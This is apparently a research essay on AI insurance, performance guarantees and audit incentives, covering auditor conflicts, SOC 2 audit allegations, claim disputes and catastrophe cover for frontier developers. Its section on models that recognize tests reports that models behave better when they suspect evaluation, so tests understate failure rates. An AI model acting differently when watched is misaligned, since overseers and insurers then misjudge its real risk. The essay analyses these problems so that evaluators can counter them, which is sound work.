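The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the plants received all the parts of the new system together. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped on its own, and they argue that each part depends on the others. If plants can still choose their auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when somebody rechecks a few reports. If auditors are paid more but nobody rechecks their work, they can still take side payments. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements still has a reason to skip them.

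Insurers could copy most of this for AI. A group of them could keep a list of approved evaluators, assign one at random to each applicant, and pay the fees from a charge on every premium. If an evaluation costs $20,000, having a second evaluator repeat one in five would add an average of $4,000 per applicant. An evaluator that falsified ten reports would then have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. The second evaluator would need access to the same version of the product, because an AI agent can change more than a boiler in ten days.

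Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but they cite some related evidence from finance. Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. A lender that accepts a technical report commissioned by the borrower should probably expect the same bias. The lender could instead choose the reviewer itself and add the fee to the cost of the loan.

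Under AIUC-1, the vendor chooses its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. AIUC has another because it both issues the certification and sells insurance. No AI insurer seems to have published a system for assigning auditors at random and rechecking their work.

### Unreliable compliance reports

Vendors often show insurers the report of a SOC 2 security audit. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that automates preparation for these audits, of faking them. The writer alleged that the company produced false evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them, and used audit firms that approved reports without proper checks (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*).

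Delve denied this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that licensed, independent auditors test each customer's controls and issue the final report, and that the documents Delve supplies are only templates. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik writes that the company grew quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. Delve offered customers free re-audits, began removing audit firms from its network, and halted automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik still describes the posts as a smear campaign based on stolen and distorted data.

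No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegations, so they remain unproven. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if such certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the liability. An insurer that gave a discount for a flawed certificate would have a similar problem.

A related danger is that an audit firm's SOC 2 audits all have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Such audits don't meet professional standards. The AICPA, which governs SOC 2, has described this danger without naming any firm, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Peer reviewers who see warning signs may now compare several of a firm's audits, often about five, because one is often not enough.

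Checking five files is an improvement, but it can easily miss a firm that copies only some of its work. If 30% of a firm's reports are copies of one another, a random five will include at least two copies only 47% of the time. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires a review only every three years, so a firm that issues 300 reports a year will issue 900 between reviews. In Gujarat, the colleges rechecked a fifth of the readings by taking new measurements instead of reading the auditor's file.

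The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), found large-scale copying at the financial audit firm BF Borgers, where staff reused files from earlier audits and changed the dates. The files recorded planning meetings that had never happened. Between January 2021 and June 2023, at least 75% of the relevant public filings by the firm's 369 clients relied on work that fell short of professional standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from practicing before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

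An underwriter of AI products can protect itself better than a reader of financial accounts because it can repeat part of the evaluator's work, unless the report contains only a conclusion. If the evaluator supplies its test questions, the product's raw answers and the time of each test, the underwriter can rerun fifty of the questions in an afternoon.

### Models that recognize tests

Gujarat's plants knew the dates of their ordinary audits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly that day and neglect them afterwards. An AI model may behave differently in a test even if its vendor didn't intend it to. Developers and outside testers have found that recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. In some of these studies, the models broke rules less often when they wrote this.

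This can make a premium based on tests much too low. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognizes, a its failure rate in those, and b its failure rate when it doesn't recognize a test, which is also its rate in real work. The measured failure rate is

f = r · a + (1 − r) · b

With r = 60%, a = 0.2% and b = 2%, the tests give a failure rate of 0.92%, less than half the real rate of 2%. If the agent performs 50,000 tasks a year and each failure costs $50, the insurer expects to pay out $23,000 a year and, with a 15% loading, charges $26,450. It actually pays out $50,000 a year on average. Running ten times as many tests wouldn't help, because the estimate would be more precise but still close to 0.92%.

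The insurer could look only at the tests in which the model's reasoning doesn't mention being tested. In this example, that would give the correct 2%. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the remaining tests may be easier or harder than the excluded ones.

Whether a model can recognize a test should matter much less for a valuation guarantee than for agent cover. A model that can't value a house accurately won't do better because it recognizes a test, but an agent that sometimes takes forbidden shortcuts could avoid them during one. The premium is therefore least reliable for unauthorized actions, which several of the new agent policies cover.

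The best countermeasure is probably to review a random sample of real sessions. If reviewers find 20 failures in 1,000 sessions when the tests predicted nine, the insurer should use the higher figure. A new agent has no real sessions, so the insurer could charge a provisional premium and adjust it after three months. Testers can also make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real work.

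A vendor may recognize a test too. If it knows which account belongs to the tester, it can send that account's requests to a better model. Testing through an ordinary customer's account, with the customer's permission, would prevent this.

Tests can also be too short. Trout and colleagues note that a model that first refuses a forbidden request will often comply by the tenth prompt, so they want testers to use longer conversations. They add that a test's rigor depends on how much access the applicant gives the evaluator, so they suggest that insurers reward deeper access with meaningfully lower premiums.

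### Disputes over whether to pay

When a claim arrives, the person who determines what happened often works for a company with money at stake. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its detector will catch 98% of a bank's frauds, and the bank has 1,000 frauds in a year. If the detector misses 18, it has caught 98.2% and the vendor owes nothing. If the bank decides that five disputed purchases were also missed frauds, the figure drops to 97.7% and the vendor has to pay. The bank may sincerely believe that all five were fraud, and a vendor that does its own counting could just as sincerely decide that they weren't.

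The contract can reduce this problem by defining fraud before the year begins and giving doubtful cases to an outsider who doesn't know how the detector classified them. House prices are easier to check because neither party controls the county records.

Late information tends to favor the vendor. A bank knows about the frauds its detector caught as soon as it has confirmed them, but it may learn of a missed fraud only when a customer complains. Suppose the detector misses 30 of 1,000 frauds, and customers report 12 of those only after the final count. The bank will count 18 misses among 988 known frauds, and a detector that caught 97% will appear to have caught 98.2%. Delaying the final count by a few months would fix most of this, but the bank would also wait longer for its money.

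Even rechecking the parts that a factory's inspection system passed may show little about how well the system works. If 200 of 10,000 parts are defective and the system catches 95% of them, a random sample of 500 passed parts will contain no defects about 60% of the time. If the system catches only 80%, that will still happen about 13% of the time. The factory would need a much larger sample to prove a claim under a 95% guarantee, and the reinspection may cost more than the guarantee would pay.

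Customers can also lose money when performance falls but doesn't reach the trigger. Suppose a vendor guarantees a P10 of 90% and normally achieves 96%. If its P10 drops to 91%, a lender that makes 1,000 loans a year gets 50 more bad valuations. At an average cost of $5,000 each, the lender loses $250,000 and gets no compensation. A threshold of 95% would cover most of that drop, but a model with a true P10 of 96% would miss it by chance in about 5% of years, so the cover would be more expensive.

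Disputes over cause are hardest to settle when nobody kept a proper log. In the US, the policyholder usually has to prove that the policy covers a loss, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Without a proper log, a company that claims its agent exceeded its authority may lose the claim because it can't show what the agent did. But an insurer relying on an exclusion for base model failures may have to pay because it can't prove that the base model was at fault. A vendor whose policy has such an exclusion therefore has some reason to keep poor logs.

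Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. But investigators can't reconstruct events that weren't recorded, so the policy should also specify which logs the vendor must keep and for how long, and who bears the loss if any are missing.

### Insurers that check too little

Competition can make insurers less interested in a strict check. Trout cites critics who have documented insurers underpricing risks to win market share and encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

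In the market described earlier, careful vendors have an expected loss of $20,000 a year and careless ones $100,000. One insurer spends $10,000 to test each applicant, rejects the careless ones and charges the rest $30,000. A rival skips the tests and charges everyone $25,000. Careful vendors save $5,000 by moving to the rival, and careless ones can get insurance only there. With ten vendors of each kind, the rival collects $500,000 a year in premiums and should expect to pay $1.2 million in claims. But it has about a 28% chance of no claims in its first year, and it would then look like the better-run company. The first insurer may drop its tests before the rival's losses appear.

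In a soft market, insurance prices fall and terms loosen. Trout and colleagues argue that common standards and audits then help prevent a race to the bottom, because they set a minimum that every underwriter expects. They also want reinsurers to require minimum checks from the insurers they cover. This second idea seems more promising, since a reinsurer has its own money at risk and can see the results of several competitors.

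Managing general agents have an even weaker reason to be strict if their commission depends on volume. Suppose an agent earns 15% of premiums. By relaxing its tests, it brings in an extra $5 million in premiums from vendors whose expected claims total $6 million. The agent earns $750,000, and the insurer can expect to lose $1.75 million.

Making the agent share the loss helps only if the share is large. An agent that bore 20% of the insurer's loss would pay $350,000 and still come out $400,000 ahead because of the extra sales. The share would have to exceed 43% for lax testing to become unprofitable for the agent. An insurer could instead hold back the commission until the claims are known and pay it only if the policies were profitable. That might be difficult for a young firm that needs the commission to pay its staff.

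### Countermeasures in current products

AI insurers publish few of their contract terms, so some may use countermeasures that outsiders don't know about.

| Weakness | Who gains | Countermeasure | Known use in current AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor selects its best records | Vendor | The insurer chooses the records from a full customer list | None known; Munich Re does review how vendors collect and separate their data |
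| Test questions leak into training | Vendor | New or hidden test cases | Kennedy's blind tests of valuation models; no policy known to require them |
| The metric misses costly errors | Vendor | Weight errors by the money lost | Possible in Armilla's warranty, which can use a business outcome as its metric |
| The product changes after the test | Vendor | A retest of every release, and logs of model versions | Partial: AIUC-1 requires new tests every three months |
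| The customer uses the product for other work | Customer, until a loss | Notice and repricing of new uses | Partial: Munich Re covers only agreed uses |
| The audited firm chooses and pays the auditor | Vendor and auditor | Random assignment, central payment and rechecks | None known |
| The model recognizes tests | Vendor | A review of real sessions | None known to set premiums this way |
| One side controls the ground truth | The side that counts | An outside record or a blind reviewer | None known; Richpanel counts its own results but must show its figures |
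| Missed errors surface late | Vendor and its insurer | A later final count | None known |
| Losses stay below the trigger | Vendor and its insurer | A higher threshold or graded payments | Mosaic sets the threshold separately for each model |
| Logs are missing | The side that doesn't have to prove its case | Required logs, and a rule for missing ones | AIUC recommends detailed logs; its policy terms aren't public |
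| The insurer or its agent relaxes the tests | Agent, and careless vendors | Reinsurers' minimum checks, and commission that depends on claims | None known |

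## Whether insurance and lending make AI makers more careful and more accurate

An insurer's check can make a vendor's claims more accurate, its product less harmful, or both. Suppose a valuation vendor advertises a P10 of 90% and its insurer finds that the true figure is 84%. If the vendor corrects its advertisement, the claim becomes accurate but the model makes as many errors as before. Some lenders may still avoid losses by responding to the corrected figure and lending a smaller share of each valuation. If the vendor instead raises the model's P10 to 90%, the original claim becomes true and the model makes fewer errors. A vendor can also reduce harm without changing any claim, for example by capping the refunds its AI agent can issue.

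Insurance may not make AI vendors more careful or more accurate. A vendor that hires better lawyers or keeps fewer records may pay less in damages while its customers lose just as much.

### The argument that insurers act as regulators

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers could often regulate safety better than governments do. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from every loss it prevents. It also sees the losses of many customers, so it may know better than any of them which precautions are worth the money. A condensed version for the Cato Institute adds that an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, whereas a government agency doesn't.

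Insurers can also offer vendors a choice where a regulator would impose a rule. In an earlier example, a vendor could spend $30,000 a year on monitoring and retraining to reduce its expected losses by $50,000. Suppose a second vendor would need to spend $70,000 for the same reduction. A rule requiring both to do the work would cost them $100,000 and reduce expected losses by $100,000, for no net gain. If an insurer instead offered each a $50,000 premium discount for doing the work, only the first vendor would do it, spending $30,000 to reduce expected losses by $50,000, a net gain of $20,000.

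Ben-Shahar and Logue give many examples of insurers that do more than set prices. Car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models, and they lobbied for mandatory airbags. Insurers also turn vague legal duties into specific instructions. A court might decide after an accident that an AI vendor should have taken reasonable care, but the vendor's insurer could tell it beforehand to test every release.

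They also defend the practice of checking an application closely only after a claim, because it encourages truthful answers cheaply. Suppose 1,000 vendors buy cover, 50 of them later claim, and a full investigation costs $10,000. Investigating every vendor would cost $10 million. Investigating only those who claim would cost $500,000 and still give all 1,000 a reason to answer truthfully. But that reason is weak for a start-up with few assets, as the earlier calculation of penalties showed.

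Their article names financial statements as another area where insurance could help. An insurer that had to pay investors for errors in a company's accounts would want to check the accounts first. If the insurer also chose the auditor, the company couldn't pick a lenient one. An insured performance guarantee is similar because the insurer pays if the vendor's figure is wrong.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist apply the argument to AI in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They compare AI insurance to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which they credit with rewarding safer building. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout was consulting for it at the time.

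### The argument against

Critics answer that insurers often just correct a problem that insurance created. Without insurance, the first vendor would pay for monitoring anyway, but full cover at a fixed premium removes its reason to do so. A discount that persuades the vendor to resume monitoring is useful, but it leaves customers no safer than if the vendor had never bought insurance.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors whose criticisms Trout discusses, also doubt that insurers in a competitive market will spend much on prevention. Suppose an insurer pays $100,000 for research that lowers its customers' claims by $40,000 a year for five years. It would save $200,000 if all the customers stayed. But rivals can offer these safer customers lower premiums, and if half of those remaining leave at the end of each year, the insurer saves only $77,500.

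Abraham and Schwarcz don't count deductibles as a way to make people careful, since a deductible is the part of a loss that the policy doesn't cover. Trout partly disagrees, because even a small deductible can change behavior a lot.

### Trout's framework

Trout tries to establish when each side is right. He starts with the care a firm would take if it considered all the harm it might cause, then looks at what reduces that care before anybody buys insurance. For example, the firm may have too few assets to pay for the harm, its managers may be overconfident, or rivals may be able to copy its safety research. Insurance adds moral hazard, so it reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent harm more than make up for that.

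Trout's model has no numbers, but an example shows why the starting point matters. Here the same insurer covers two vendors and its checks work equally well on both:

| Yearly chance of a serious loss | Vendor in a careless market | Vendor in a careful market |
|---|---|---|
| With every worthwhile precaution | 2% | 2% |
| Before it buys insurance | 6% | 2.5% |
| With insurance but no checks | 8% | 4.5% |
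| With insurance and checks | 3% | 3% |
| Overall effect of insurance | 3 points lower | 0.5 points higher |

Trout finds that insurers work harder to prevent losses for large commercial customers, and that specialist insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) do best at preventing them. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than others. A small business that buys an AI clause with a $500,000 limit should therefore expect little help.

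#### Ordinary product failures

Trout concludes that insurers can do least to make vendors more careful when a product harms its own customers, particularly through small, frequent failures. Customers notice such failures and stop buying, so the vendor already has a reason to fix them. A company that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts, for example, would win customers whether or not it had insurance. Insurers could do the most to prevent rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customer complaints don't warn the company beforehand.

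AIUC, Trout's employer, did not fund the article. AIUC sells insurance for the kind of failure where Trout sees the least potential, so its commercial interest is unlikely to explain this conclusion.

Performance guarantees mostly concern these ordinary failures. If Trout is right, insuring a guarantee usually won't make a product much safer than competition would have. But Trout also finds that insurers can help firms prove their quality to customers through warranties and certificates, so the main benefit of an insured guarantee may be more accurate claims about the product.

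Insurance should help most when customers can't check a model's accuracy themselves. Suppose a small lender makes 50 loans a year using a model with an advertised P10 of 90% and a true P10 of 84%. The lender should expect eight bad valuations instead of five, but a model whose P10 really was 90% would still produce eight or more about 12% of the time. An insurer with 5,000 valuations from all the vendor's customers would expect 500 bad ones and find about 800, too many to be explained by chance. The vendor loses business to competitors only if customers learn this, so the insurer would help most by requiring the vendor to publish the tested figure.

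### Evidence from other industries

The best-known success is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity, according to Trout and colleagues. It shows that competing insurers can set up a lasting testing body, but it is weaker evidence of how many fires the insurers prevented, because equipment, wiring and building codes also changed over the following decades. An AI agent is also harder to certify than a lamp, because a vendor may update its agent every week, while a factory can keep making the lamp that the laboratory tested.

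Trout and colleagues also cite the Closed Claims Project, in which anesthesiologists studied insurers' files of closed malpractice cases to find out what had gone wrong. They credit the resulting advice with helping to sharply reduce deaths. Better monitoring equipment came into use in the same period, so the decline wasn't due to the claims data alone. The project is still a good model for AI because it didn't require accurate pricing, only that insurers share their files. AI insurers would first have to label the AI losses in theirs.

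Nuclear power provides evidence both for and against the idea that insurance makes companies more careful. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers plants' liability to the public, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. But the plants already had liability insurance when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Trout notes that nobody knows how many such accidents there would have been without the insurer.

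After the accident, the operators realized that one careless plant could ruin the whole industry. They set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer covers only plants that belong to the institute, and the inspections affect the premium. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But a government regulator also backed the inspectors, who in one case got a plant owner's top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the regulator. The improvement in safety therefore can't be credited to insurance alone.

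Cyber insurance has the best financial data. An insurer's loss ratio is the share of its premiums that it pays out in claims. In 2017, the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion in insured losses, yet the industry's loss ratio was only 32.4%. From 2015 to 2017, only about 5% of the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies had ratios above 100%. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, then fell after insurers raised their prices.

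These numbers show that cyber insurers have charged enough overall, but not that policyholders became more secure. An insurer can make a profit while attacks increase if it raises premiums or excludes the largest losses. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard. That is plausible, but companies also had their own reasons to adopt it as attacks increased.

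Trout cites several studies that measure behavior more directly:

| Type of insurance | Finding |
|---|---|
| Car insurance with monitoring | Safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring, and became 30% safer still |
| Car insurance in general | Strong evidence of moral hazard |
| Cover for small, frequent pollution | Sometimes more pollution, at best a weak improvement |
| Cover for large spills and leaking storage tanks | Less harm |
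| Directors' liability | Insurers often did little to limit corporate misconduct |
| Employers' liability for discrimination | Insurers mainly coached employers to avoid lawsuits |

The pollution studies fit Trout's theory that insurers do more good when losses are large and rare. The result for monitored drivers suggests that monitoring customers can work even for small losses, as long as it costs little. An AI agent's logs might keep that cost low too. The finding on directors' insurance is the most discouraging for accurate reporting, because investors' lawsuits against directors are often about false statements.

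### The warning from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers won't do much to improve AI safety. Schwarcz also co-wrote the earlier criticism with Abraham. Trout's account of their research includes four reasons to doubt that insurers will help.

Cyber insurers have found it hard to measure how secure an individual company is, so they base premiums largely on things they can easily verify, such as its size and industry. Suppose two companies of the same size and industry have a 2% and a 6% chance each year of a $1 million loss. If both pay $50,000 a year, the riskier company gets no discount for reducing its risk to 2%, even though that would save the insurer $40,000 a year on average.

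The risk also changes quickly as attackers adopt new methods, and AI products change at least as fast. An insurer that learns which precautions worked last year may therefore recommend the wrong ones this year.

Insurers can limit their own losses by covering less, without preventing any harm. Cyber policies often have low limits or exclude catastrophes, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar terms for AI. Someone else then bears the losses that the policy doesn't cover.

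The most serious problem is that an insurer can save money by helping a policyholder avoid liability. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information about a breach secret. This secrecy can reduce what a company pays in court, but it also makes it harder for others to learn how the attack succeeded. If an AI insurer did the same after an agent deleted a customer's database, other users of that agent might not hear about the fault before it affected them.

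#### Whether tests can replace questionnaires

Trout and colleagues respond to the first two problems by recommending that insurers test AI systems directly. They compare these tests to penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a company's network. Trout adds that an insurer can require specific protections even if it can't calculate how much each one reduces the risk. A crude price based on size is also somewhat useful, because a company pays more as it deploys a risky product more widely.

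The Institute for Law & AI published another reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, by an author who also works for AIUC. The author asks whether outside verification will help or become a formality, and whether insurers will reduce harm or only shield policyholders from lawsuits.

Cyber insurance gives some reason for concern that insurers may not test AI products even when good tests exist. Travelers insured International Control Services on the basis of a signed statement, although penetration tests existed. Insurers won't use a test they don't think is worth paying for, and small premiums can't cover the cost. Testing may therefore spread first among vendors with many customers, and the smaller companies that buy from them would still benefit.

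Testing doesn't solve the problem with lawyers either, and could make it worse. If an insurer's test finds a fault, a customer who sues may use the test report to prove that the vendor knew about it. This gives the vendor a reason to avoid testing or keep the results secret.

Performance guarantees have an advantage here because a customer can claim without proving negligence, so hiding a report doesn't reduce the payment. Trout similarly argues that insurers prevent more harm when liability is strict, meaning a company must pay whether or not it was careless.

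### Evidence that insurance has changed an AI product

There is little public evidence that an insurer has made an AI product better, and most of it comes from companies that sell the insurance or the product. ElevenLabs' statement that its agents did well in tests does not show that they improved. Schellman's account of AIUC's certification is more encouraging, because AIUC helps companies close gaps in their safeguards before it tests them. This has probably made some of those companies' agents safer, but nobody has published how often the agents failed before and after.

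The evidence that insurance and lending make claims more accurate is slightly better. MKIII's warranty uses accuracy thresholds that an outside company, Armilla, verified. It is unclear whether Armilla changed them, because MKIII might have promised the same thresholds anyway. A clearer example comes from regulators, who barred Workado from advertising an accuracy figure without evidence.

The effect of price is even harder to judge. An insurer may offer a discount for a good test result, but if the vendor already had that result, the discount only rewards past work. To test whether discounts improve products, an insurer could offer one to a random half of its applicants and measure the accuracy of all the applicants' products a year later. This would cost far less than building a new insurance market on a mistaken assumption. If the yearly change in P10 has a standard deviation of four percentage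 points across vendors, a trial with 100 vendors in each group could reliably detect an average improvement of about 1.6 points.

Refusing to insure AI might have a larger effect than pricing it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes insurance as the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the US, and says it currently regulates "by withdrawal". On this view, many businesses can't go ahead with activities they can't insure. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors. The survey doesn't show that insurance exclusions caused the slowdown, and the same report puts growth in companies' spending on advanced AI in 2025 at over 300%.

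Exclusions may slow the use of AI, but they don't encourage better products. An exclusion that applies equally to well-tested and untested models gives the vendor no reason to test. It does remove moral hazard, because the policyholder bears its own losses, but the policyholder will be careful only if it has noticed the exclusion and can afford to pay for those losses.

In the Gujarat experiment, better checks led auditors to report more truthfully and plants to pollute less. But those plants faced a regulator that could punish them. An AI insurer can raise a premium or refuse cover, and a vendor that doesn't need insurance can ignore both.

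### Why lenders have a weaker effect

A lender to an AI vendor has no stake in the product once the loan is repaid. Suppose a vendor owes $1 million in two years and is considering a $200,000 project to prevent lawsuits that would arrive in four years at the earliest. The lender gains nothing from the project and would rather the vendor kept the cash. But if the model's errors were about to drive customers away, the lender would want them fixed immediately. Lenders therefore mostly push for improvements that customers already demand, and add little pressure of their own.

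A loan can make a vendor less careful. Trout cites studies in which companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. A company struggling to survive may cut whatever doesn't bring in money this year. If a vendor's loan requires it to keep revenue above $8 million and it has $8.1 million, it may release a new version before it finishes testing. To avoid this, lenders could agree in advance not to count spending on tests against the borrower's financial targets.

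Lenders could do more to encourage accurate reporting. If a borrower must state its P10 every quarter, and a false figure would put it in default, it has good reason to measure P10 properly. But lenders to AI companies mainly ask about revenue, and they can protect themselves without correcting a borrower's claims. Builder.ai's lenders, for example, recovered most of their money by taking it from the company's accounts.

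A bank that uses an AI model itself has a much stronger interest in the model's accuracy. But if it responds to unexpected defaults with an overlay (a manual adjustment to the model's estimates) instead of demanding a better model, the vendor's other customers may keep relying on the wrong figures.

### Losses too large for the developer to pay

The developers of the most advanced models could cause far larger losses than a valuation vendor could. The largest possible losses might exceed everything a developer owns, which would make it as judgment-proof as a small start-up. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance per year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million. A $300 million precaution that halved the chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer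 only $100 million. A precaution that halved the size of the disaster would save the developer nothing, since the remaining $50 billion in harm would still exceed its assets.

Noema makes the same point with a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even larger. The article proposes that courts instead use punitive damages in smaller cases, where the developer can afford to pay, to charge it for the much larger disaster it risked.

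Trout was surprised to find that judgment-proofness, where a company has too little money to pay the damages it owes, is probably not the main problem. Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover, based on their finances in mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many of the start-ups might not, though the leading start-ups have grown a great deal since then. But a disaster could cost far more than insurers would cover, and a $1 trillion liability would have exceeded the net assets of each of the four large companies at the time.

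Trout gives more weight to other problems. Developers are racing for market share, and a safety breakthrough may help competitors as much as the company that paid for it. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% said safety research should have a higher priority. One developer may also release a dangerous model that all the others would have held back. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, there is a 40% chance that at least one releases it.

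#### How much cover developers can get

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover a developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for around 6% to 10% of the limit a year. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance, by comparison, typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects that no insurer would sell coverage much above $500 million, which fits the warning in Anthropic's stock market filing.

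Developers may also have little reason to buy insurance. A large company can instead set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. This can be a sensible way to manage money, but any loss stays within the group and no independent insurer has to approve the product. Trout therefore expects captives to do little or nothing to make developers more careful.

Developers could also sell the risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which regulators might make mandatory. Investors would put money into a separate company that holds it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a regular fee. If a defined disaster happened, the investors' money would go towards the losses instead of being returned to them. With a $500 million bond and a fee of 8%, the developer would pay $40 million a year. The fee would give the public a rough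 idea of how dangerous investors think the developer is. But investors might know little about the model, and a developer that has already sold a bond at a fixed fee has less reason to be careful until it sells the next one.

### Mandatory insurance and a mutual

Trout doesn't expect developers to buy enough cover voluntarily, and compares two ways of requiring it. The first would make many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers could exclude catastrophes, and large developers could use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Trout thinks this would achieve almost nothing, since companies already insure many small risks and customers already punish ordinary failures.

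The second would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons, and the policy couldn't exclude them. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength and couldn't be a captive (an insurer owned by the developer it covers). Since no ordinary insurer would sell such a policy, the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies cover them jointly.

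A mutual would have engineers who understand the models, and its members would share the benefits of any safety research it paid for. Members would also have a reason to watch each other, because with five equal members, a $2 billion claim against one would cost each $400 million. That is modest for a company worth hundreds of billions, so damage to the whole industry's reputation would probably worry them more.

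The nuclear industry's history suggests that members of a mutual insurer should pay in advance. From 1975, US plant operators had to share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they owed nothing until one happened. They formed a mutual and an effective inspection body only after Three Mile Island.

Even $2 billion of cover would do little through its price alone to make the developer more careful. In the $100 billion disaster example, it would raise the amount at stake for the developer and its insurer from $20 billion to $22 billion. Halving the risk would then save them $110 million instead of $100 million, which is still less than the $300 million cost of the precaution. Most of the benefit would have to come from the mutual's inspections, research and power to refuse cover.

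The mutual would also have very few members to share a loss. If each of the five paid $120 million a year, a single $2 billion claim would use up more than three years of premiums, and the claim could come in the first year. The mutual would need reinsurance, a right to demand more money from its members, or help from the government. Government help can cause moral hazard, particularly if everyone pays the same price for it. Trout cites evidence of this among insurers in the US program for terrorism risk.

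Insurers would also find it hard to set prices, because no one has data on AI catastrophes. Trout accepts this but notes that a government agency would have the same problem. Trout also concedes that a single liability insurer might oppose better safety standards if the law judges developers by what is normal in their industry. One developer's improvement could then make the others look negligent and lead to more claims. Strict liability would remove this reason to keep standards low.

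A mutual owned by the largest developers could also be too lenient with them or too harsh on newcomers. If a new developer can't legally operate without cover, its competitors would in effect decide whether it may enter the market. Independent directors and a right of appeal to a regulator would reduce this danger.

Some people worry that insurers would lobby against new liability for their customers, or that governments would rely on insurers and never develop their own expertise. Trout cites a study of US liability reforms that found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. The concern about expertise seems more serious, because the nuclear inspectors were effective partly thanks to a strong public regulator.

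Any such scheme also needs a law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued in comments to a California policy group that insurance without liability won't make companies bear the costs of that harm. If a developer would owe nothing after a disaster, an insurer has nothing to charge for. California's S.B. 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Unlike a bill the governor vetoed a year earlier, it doesn't focus on liability for harm, and it limits financial penalties to $1 million. The law may make developers' reports more accurate, but it gives insurers little new reason to make developers more careful.
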